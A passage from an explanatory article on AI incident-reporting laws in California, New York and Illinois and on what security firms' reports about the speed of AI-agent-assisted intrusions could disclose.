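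Legal duties could reduce this dependence. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large AI developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents. From 1 January 2027, New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report them within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. It will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

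These laws will probably do more to expose accidents like the one at OpenAI than to measure crime. They apply to AI developers, not to the victims or the security companies that hold most of the logs, and they mainly cover catastrophic risks. A criminal who uses an agent to steal one company's customer records may never appear in a report required by these laws.

### What a report on speed should disclose

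Security companies could publish the missing total, the number of intrusions they investigated, without naming clients. Suppose a company investigated 400 intrusions in a year, confirmed that an AI agent was used in 12, suspected it in another 30, and had logs too poor to judge another 100. The share of intrusions involving an agent would be between 3% and 35.5%. This wide range would show how much is uncertain, and the company could repeat the count every year.

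For a single attack, a useful report would state:

- when the clock started and stopped, and what the attacker had prepared or stolen beforehand
- how much of the time was active, and when the longest pauses fell
- which decisions people made, and how long the agents waited for them
- what evidence of AI use there is apart from speed
- who the human comparison is, what tools they had, and whether anyone timed them
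- whether the target was a real organisation, a decoy or a simulation
- how many other cases the investigators examined, including failures, and why they chose this one
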